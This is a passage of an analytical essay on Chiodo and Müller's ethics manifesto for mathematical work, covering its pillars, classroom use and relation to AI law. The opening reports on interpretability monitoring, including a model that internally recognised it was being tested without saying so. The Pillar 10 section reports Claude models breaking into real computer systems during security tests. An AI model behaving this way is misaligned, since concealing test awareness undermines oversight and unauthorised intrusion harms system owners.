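A team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to explain such models completely by breaking them into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

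One of Lindsey's reasons is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way. Written reasoning is therefore becoming a less complete record of how a model reached its answer, and developers increasingly need to inspect its activations, the numbers it computes internally.

Researchers can already translate some model activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in plain language and another to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have kept much of the information. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases where the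 model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a faithful explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey does not consider this kind of monitoring reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

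Developers can therefore investigate a suspicious answer and sometimes find its cause, but they cannot reliably explain every answer. Someone who wants to know why a model turned down their loan would need more than that. Read strictly, the checkbox rules out large language models for such decisions. Chiodo and Müller allow for the level of risk, however, so a model that suggests recipes could pass. A lender can often use a simpler formula instead. The decision is harder when an opaque model performs much better, as it might in medical diagnosis. The team then has to rely more on limiters, monitoring and audits, which don't require a full explanation.

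### Pillar 9: costs, politics and trust

The environmental harm in this pillar includes harm from development, the supply chain and any extra consumption the product encourages. The social harm includes poor pay for programmers and data labellers abroad, and harm to people who depend on whatever the product replaces. Teams should also consider what else the money could have paid for.

Chiodo and Müller then treat the choice of problem as political. A city that commissions a model of street drug dealing but not one of wage theft has made a political choice before anyone writes an equation. The team has to examine its own values and decide whom it would refuse to work with.

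The team also lists its friends, its "ideological enemies" and anyone who might want to harm the project. The exercise is slightly odd because a resident who objects to predictive policing could end up on the same list as a hacker who wants to sabotage it. The team should defend itself against the hacker but answer the resident's objections. A later checkbox is better on this point, with an instruction to adapt the product in response to opposition.

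The last part of the pillar distinguishes trust, which is people's confidence in a product, from trustworthiness, which is whether the product deserves it. Advertising can increase trust without making the product more trustworthy. Chiodo and Müller want teams to earn trust through careful development and demonstrable reliability, and to explain when the product fails and when not to use it. If users rely on it too much, the team should reduce their trust. Safety should also be built into the whole system, since a later owner can easily remove a filter added at the end.

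One less careful checkbox tells teams to publicise benefits and risks to show that the product is a "tool for good" overall. A team should say this only if it has found it to be true.

### Do theorems have politics?

The pillar takes its title from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technical objects can embody arrangements of power. His best-known example was the low bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on them. Historians have since disputed the story. Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular political order, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

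In *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics*, Müller and Chiodo (2023) extend the idea to all of mathematics. They define politics as any action that directly or indirectly affects someone, including that person's values or wishes, and assume that every human or machine activity is political in this sense. Mathematicians choose their problems, axioms and notation, and these choices reflect somebody's wishes or norms. Müller and Chiodo conclude that every product of mathematical work has politics, even "2+3=5", which relies on one widely accepted system of counting and notation among several.

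Their best example is the neutron diffusion equation, which describes how some neutrons multiply through fission while others drift away. Its solution showed that a bomb would need an obtainable amount of uranium, and this knowledge influenced the Second World War before anyone had built one. This is close to what Winner had in mind, because a mathematical result changed what governments tried to do. But the result is about uranium, so it provides little evidence about pure mathematics.

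The conclusion that pure mathematics is political follows almost entirely from the definition. If every activity is political, then proving a theorem about prime numbers is political only in the sense that making tea is. Showing that a mathematician's choices are political also doesn't by itself show that the resulting theorem is. A government may favour one branch of mathematics, and an empire may spread one system of numerals, but neither affects whether a theorem is true.

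Müller and Chiodo defend their assumptions as morally necessary, because otherwise people could do harm in areas where nobody judges them. That is a reason to hold mathematicians responsible for what they do, but it does not require every theorem to be political, since we can blame someone for using a neutral fact to hurt people.

A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. A theorem can become political when people use it to change who has power over whom. Results about prime numbers became political when people used them to build encryption that can keep messages secret from governments. On this view, a pure mathematician should watch for new uses of a result but need not treat every lemma as political. This narrower claim is enough for Pillar 9, because the teams it addresses are building products.

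### Pillar 10: emergencies

Chiodo and Müller assume that things will go wrong. They say a development team should list possible emergencies and work out the best, most likely and worst outcome of each. The team should also plan for its own disbanding, since its product may outlast it or pass to an owner with different values.

Chiodo and Müller want attention for both frequent minor problems and rare catastrophes, but give no formula for ranking them. Multiplying probability by cost, the obvious method, can mislead. A 50% chance of losing £10,000 has an expected cost of £5,000, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £40 million has an expected cost of £4,000. This method ranks the smaller loss first, although the larger one could destroy a company. Some harms, such as deaths, should not be reduced to a price.

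For each emergency, the team compares how quickly it can notice and respond with how quickly the harm spreads. If a program recommends drug doses for 200 patients a day and the team reviews its output every Monday morning, a fault that appears first thing on Tuesday affects 1,200 patients before anyone looks. Giving a nurse the authority to switch the program off might solve this problem, but a better model would not. Some problems develop too slowly or invisibly for any alarm to catch, and Chiodo and Müller ask teams to admit when this is so.

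The response plan has to include non-mathematical actions. In the example, staff might telephone the affected patients and return to paper charts. Everyone in the plan needs a clear role and regular rehearsals, and everyone else needs to know how they could help. Team members also need someone to talk to, because discovering that their work has hurt people can be distressing. In an emergency, the team should call in help early and check that the problem fits the plan before following it.

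Afterwards, the team works out what happened and what to change, without blaming individuals. This is hard to combine with the earlier pillars, which give responsibilities to named people, because the person responsible for a failed check has a reason to keep quiet. The team could tell its members beforehand that it will punish concealment but not honest mistakes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is an example of a public interim debriefing. It followed four incidents. In three of them, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after an outside evaluator's faulty setup had let them reach the internet. The fourth occurred in tests by AISI. Anthropic identified an operational security failure and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. It described changes to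 containment and monitoring, and planned an independent review.

Anthropic had already reported both problems in earlier documentation of the models. Chiodo and Müller tell teams to check whether an emergency was in their original plan and whether they had judged the risk correctly. For Anthropic, that would mean finding out why its precautions did not stop behaviour it already knew about.

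## How teams are meant to use it, and the evidence that it works

### The routine

Chiodo and Müller want a team to read the whole manifesto before it starts its project, to see how the pillars fit the work plan and what to do first. The team then rereads it repeatedly. Chiodo and Müller expect the team to find a few more checkboxes relevant each time, because it will know more about its product. A team that understood its problem completely could go through the pillars once, in order, but teams almost never have that understanding.

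A manager can print a pillar on one sheet, bring it to a meeting and say "Let's look at this today". Before starting a new pillar, the team should briefly discuss its members' assumptions. A cryptographer and a product manager may read the same question differently, partly because Chiodo and Müller chose open wording to suit many fields. In their experience, rushing these conversations can damage a project.

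A team may skip a checkbox only if it can explain why the point is irrelevant, and failing to see its relevance is not enough. For example, a team forecasting electricity demand from meter readings can skip the point about the care of data labellers if nobody labels anything. The check for missing or misrepresented groups is still relevant, even though the readings contain no names, because a household that cannot afford heating looks the same in the data as one that needs little.

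CSER's guide adds three tips:

- Use the manifesto throughout the project. It can help with a safety audit of a finished product, but by then the team has already made most of its decisions. A plan written at the start can't foresee every problem either.
- Involve the whole team, including people with no formal responsibility for safety.
- Set aside time to study the manifesto or be taught it, because it covers subjects that a typical university curriculum leaves out.

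Chiodo and Müller say in the manifesto's introduction that they assume no background in ethics. The last tip qualifies this. Newcomers can start without training, but CSER expects them to need some before they can deal with everything.

### One problem, many checkboxes

Chiodo and Müller warn that problems and checkboxes don't match one to one. Serious problems usually arise because several things have gone wrong, so the checkbox that reveals a problem may not be enough to solve it.

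Suppose a city plans its bus service with a model based on sales from a ticketing app. One route carries 200 passengers a day, but 120 of them pay cash, so the model counts only 80 and the city halves the service. A quarter of the passengers then stop taking the bus. If app users leave at the same rate as everyone else, the model now counts 60 and recommends another cut.

The missing cash payers fall under Pillar 4, on data. The team may have overlooked them because none of its members pays cash, which falls under Pillar 2. Pillar 5 covers the decision to treat app sales as a measure of need, Pillar 7 the feedback loop, and Pillar 8 the lack of a way for passengers to complain. Fixing the data alone would not end the loop. Even if the model counted everybody, a cut in service would still reduce passenger numbers from 200 to 150, and the model could still register that drop as falling demand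 when the cut had caused it.

### What "tried and tested" means

Chiodo and Müller describe the manifesto's ideas as "tried and tested in industry, research and teaching", and the abstract of the 2025 version repeats the claim. Most of the use they cite involved earlier versions of the pillars. Chiodo spoke at QuantumBlack, an analytics firm owned by McKinsey, in January 2020 and gave a guest lecture at the London School of Economics the following month. Both talks came before he and Müller published even the early version of the pillars in *SIAM News*. In July 2020 he contributed to a study group on reopening university buildings during the pandemic, and in 2023 he spoke at a Royal Statistical Society workshop on how to build "an ethical blockchain". These talks show that professionals have heard the ideas, but not that anyone has applied them.

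The start-up consultations are better evidence. Chiodo sat on the ethics advisory group of Machine Intelligence Garage, a British support programme for AI start-ups. According to his University of Cambridge profile, he did so for three years and worked with over 25 start-ups. He used various versions of the pillars there, together with the Garage's own ethics framework, which also influenced the manifesto.

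Chiodo and Müller do not report what any of these companies changed as a result. Even if they had, the effect of the pillars would be hard to separate from the effects of the other framework and Chiodo's own advice. Without an experienced adviser to pick out the three questions that matter most to it, a team that downloads the manifesto has to find them among 67.

There appears to be no public account of a company adopting the finished text and no published evaluation of it. Some companies may well use it privately, since it is free and they would have little reason to announce it. The best evidence on the finished text comes from teaching.

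### An AI bus timetable for Canterbury

In the 2023/24 academic year, students on Chiodo's course spent a term on a hypothetical AI system to plan bus routes and timetables for a small or medium-sized city such as Canterbury. Two participants, Yasmine and Siewert, describe the exercise in *Our Experience and Learnings from the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Course*. Students of mathematics, policy, law and philosophy discussed the system for over 15 hours, working through the ten pillars.

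The students were tempted to start designing the new bus timetable straight away. For Pillar 1, they had to ask whether it would address anything that mattered to the people of Canterbury, and whether mathematics was the right tool. The mathematicians were not used to questioning the problem itself. For Pillar 2, the students realised that none of them had worked in city planning, driven a bus or used one as a visually impaired person, so they worked out how to reach people who had. When they came to the data, they asked whether they could legally use it and whether somebody could use it to exclude certain people from the buses.

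The students began the mathematics only at Pillar 5. Yasmine and Siewert suggest that this is one reason people undervalue ethics, since the discussion takes a lot of time and can look like "not work". The students then examined their modelling assumptions and the things they couldn't easily measure with a formula, along with practical matters such as computing costs and maintenance.

By Pillars 7 to 9, they had enough practice to spend an hour listing problems. They asked what would count as an error in a timetable, and whether anyone could check that the new system was better than the old one. (One way would be to introduce it on some routes first and compare them with the rest.) They also asked how new routes would change people's travel habits, and whether the political consequences could lose them their jobs. In Pillar 10, they planned safeguards and non-mathematical responses. Yasmine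 and Siewert say a typical mathematician's answer to this pillar is "I can prove that nothing will go wrong".

The exercise suggests that the pillars can help a mixed group find problems it would otherwise have overlooked. But the students had no client, budget or deadline, which are the usual reasons for cutting such discussions short. Yasmine and Siewert do not say whether the group would have gone ahead with the system, or how its design would have changed. They are also enthusiastic about the course and end by inviting others to join it. Chiodo ran the sessions himself, and in his course notes he thanks Yasmine for suggestions on the lecture about law.

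It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the manifesto. Fifteen hours with lawyers and philosophers might have uncovered many of the same problems without it. A second group with the same task and time, but without the pillars, would have made a useful comparison.

The exercise does give an idea of how much time the process takes. Spread evenly, 15 hours allows about 13 minutes for each question, or just over three minutes for each checkbox. A team of six would spend 90 person-hours on a single pass, and Chiodo and Müller want several. That seems reasonable for a system that will run a city's buses for years, but it is too much for a two-week analysis. A small team could start with the guiding questions at the top of each pillar and go into detail only where an answer is worrying.

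### Exercises, a book and student feedback

Chiodo and colleagues have also written exercises that build the pillars into ordinary mathematics teaching. They tag each exercise by topic, related disciplines, year of study and pillar. To write one, they choose an area of mathematics, one or more pillars and a political dimension. The mathematics is of first- or second-year difficulty, and students have to deal with the ethical part to solve the problem fully. Most of the exercises come with solutions, but the longer projects do not because they typically have no "right" answer.

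Chiodo and Müller recommend spending five to ten minutes on ethics at several points in a course instead of a single hour. Tutors need some preparation, since two students may reach opposite conclusions and both be able to defend them. A lecturer can also hand out the relevant pillar with an exercise, introducing students to the manifesto one sheet at a time, much as a manager might with a team.

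A book based on this approach, *Embedding Ethics and Sustainability in Mathematics Teaching*, by Chiodo, Müller and Shah, will add sustainability, ideas for a standalone course and links to the United Nations' development goals. Open Book Publishers, which plans to make it free to read, still listed it as forthcoming in March 2026.

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from the first lecture of Chiodo's course, where he asks students what "ethics in mathematics" means to them, takes them through the oil pipe and epidemic problems, and asks again about 20 minutes later. The first answers include "Nothing" and "Mathematics can't hurt anyone". Later, students suggest consulting the people affected and asking "What is the right question to be answering?" He considers the improvement dramatic. However, the students answer in front of their classmates, after two examples that make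 it fairly clear what answers he wants. He does not test whether the change lasts, and the course has no homework or exam that might show whether it does.

Feedback also comes from a larger group at Queen Mary University of London, where two undergraduates developed posters, practice questions and quizzes on ethics and sustainability. In *'Beyond the Formula'*, Mahagamage, Soud and Shah report on the use of these materials in applied mathematics teaching for 800 students. Most students had not known about these aspects of mathematics but found them interesting and relevant. This is encouraging for the teaching approach, but it does not test the manifesto or show whether the students will avoid building harmful models later.

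Müller (2026) writes in *The Ethical Turn in Mathematics Education* that the field sometimes relies on personal experience and anecdote, and that much of it still needs empirical support.

### Will it become a box-ticking exercise?

Teams could easily tick the manifesto's 277 checkboxes without much thought. Chiodo and Müller try to prevent this by telling users that many checkboxes need substantial work, and by putting questions above them instead of instructions. But a team can answer some of these questions with a simple yes, such as "Did you realise ethics takes effort?" Many checkboxes also begin with verbs such as "understand" or "appreciate", and an auditor can't verify that a team appreciated a risk in the way they could verify that it encrypted its data.

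Pritchard calls the manifesto "particularly thorough", but he warns that formal ethics processes in general can turn into compliance, where people feel nobody can blame them if they followed the procedure. Teams could partly guard against this by recording what they did or changed because of each of the 277 checkboxes. If a team changed nothing, either the project was unusually good or the team didn't examine it carefully.

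How well a checklist works also depends on the organisation using it. Chiodo and Müller drew on a Microsoft fairness checklist, which Madaio and colleagues developed with 48 practitioners and described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Madaio's team found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees already pushing for fairness. They also identified aspects of company culture that could affect whether it worked. The study is several years old, and it recorded what practitioners thought would help but did not test whether their products became fairer.

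### Whose harm counts for more?

The manifesto has no rule for weighing harm to one group against benefit to another. Suppose a new bus timetable saves 1,000 passengers three minutes a day each but adds 45 minutes a day to the journeys of 40 others, so that 50 hours are saved in total and 30 are lost. A team that minimises total travel time would adopt the timetable, while one that gives priority to the people worst affected would probably reject it.

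Chiodo and Müller ask the team to find out who wins and who loses, check whether the harm to anyone is "existential", and agree on how to measure success. They leave the decision to the team. They argue that the range of possible mathematical products is limitless, so no "ethics algorithm" could cover them all. Müller adds that the manifesto explicitly tries not to take a particular normative standpoint.

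This reply is only partly convincing. Although no rule covers every product, a team could still write one for bus timetables, such as a limit of 15 extra minutes on any passenger's journey. The manifesto is also less neutral than Müller suggests, since under one checkbox, teams are meant to adjust their goals to help close gaps in society. If the 40 passengers are poorer than the rest, that counts against the timetable, but the team still doesn't know how much. It would be better off agreeing on a rule before it sees the results, while nobody yet favours a particular timetable.

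### Everyone's job

CSER's guide makes the whole team responsible for answering the manifesto's questions, and under Pillar 5 every member should actively consider ethics. But in Pillar 1, Chiodo and Müller warn against sharing every duty among everyone, and they ask for named people in charge. According to CSER's guide, specialists are often necessary but cannot do all the work alone.

These demands are compatible if the team separates noticing problems from resolving them. Anyone can point out that the bus data leaves out cash payers, but one person has to make sure that somebody fixes it. A team of six could divide up the 67 questions, about 11 each, and everyone could still comment on all of them. The manifesto would be easier to use if it included a column for the name of the person responsible for each question.

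### Other tools and the law

The European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* in 2020, after a pilot version that Chiodo and Müller also drew on. The list covers seven requirements, including transparency, human oversight and accountability. It is useful for checking whether an AI system meets these requirements, while the manifesto is better at showing when in a project to work on them, so a team could use both. For work without AI, such as a conventional statistical model, the manifesto is a better fit.

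Tractenberg, Piercey and Buell took a more empirical approach in *Defining "Ethical Mathematical Practice"* (2024). They adapted standards from statistics and computing, asked mathematicians in the United States which ones they endorsed, and arrived at 44. These standards therefore have some documented support in the profession, which the manifesto lacks, although endorsing a standard in a survey is much easier than following it at work. Müller cites the study as a sign that many mathematicians want to do better but do not always know how. The standards describe how a good practitioner behaves, so they help a team less with planning a particular project.

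All three tools are voluntary, so the teams most likely to cause harm can ignore them. Some American states now impose duties resembling parts of Pillars 8 and 10 on the largest AI developers. The Paypers, a payments news site, summarises the laws of California and New York in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers Illinois in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

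| Subject | What the manifesto asks for | What the law requires of large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Ways to raise the alarm and a debriefing afterwards, with no deadline for telling a regulator | Reports within 15 days in California (SB 53), and within 72 hours in New York from January 2027 (RAISE Act) |
| Audits | A system that outsiders can audit | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 (SB 315) |
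| Whistleblowers | A policy written by the team | Legal protection in California (SB 53) |

The laws are stricter than the manifesto but much narrower. New York's applies to developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million, who can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The manifesto covers far more products and kinds of harm, but there is no fine for ignoring it.

A small company building Canterbury's bus system would be outside all three laws, even if it worked in the United States. Privacy and discrimination laws would still apply, but they might not require the company to report a failed timetable or let an outsider inspect the model. The city council could require both in its contract, for example through an independent audit before the system goes live and a report whenever a route loses its service by mistake.
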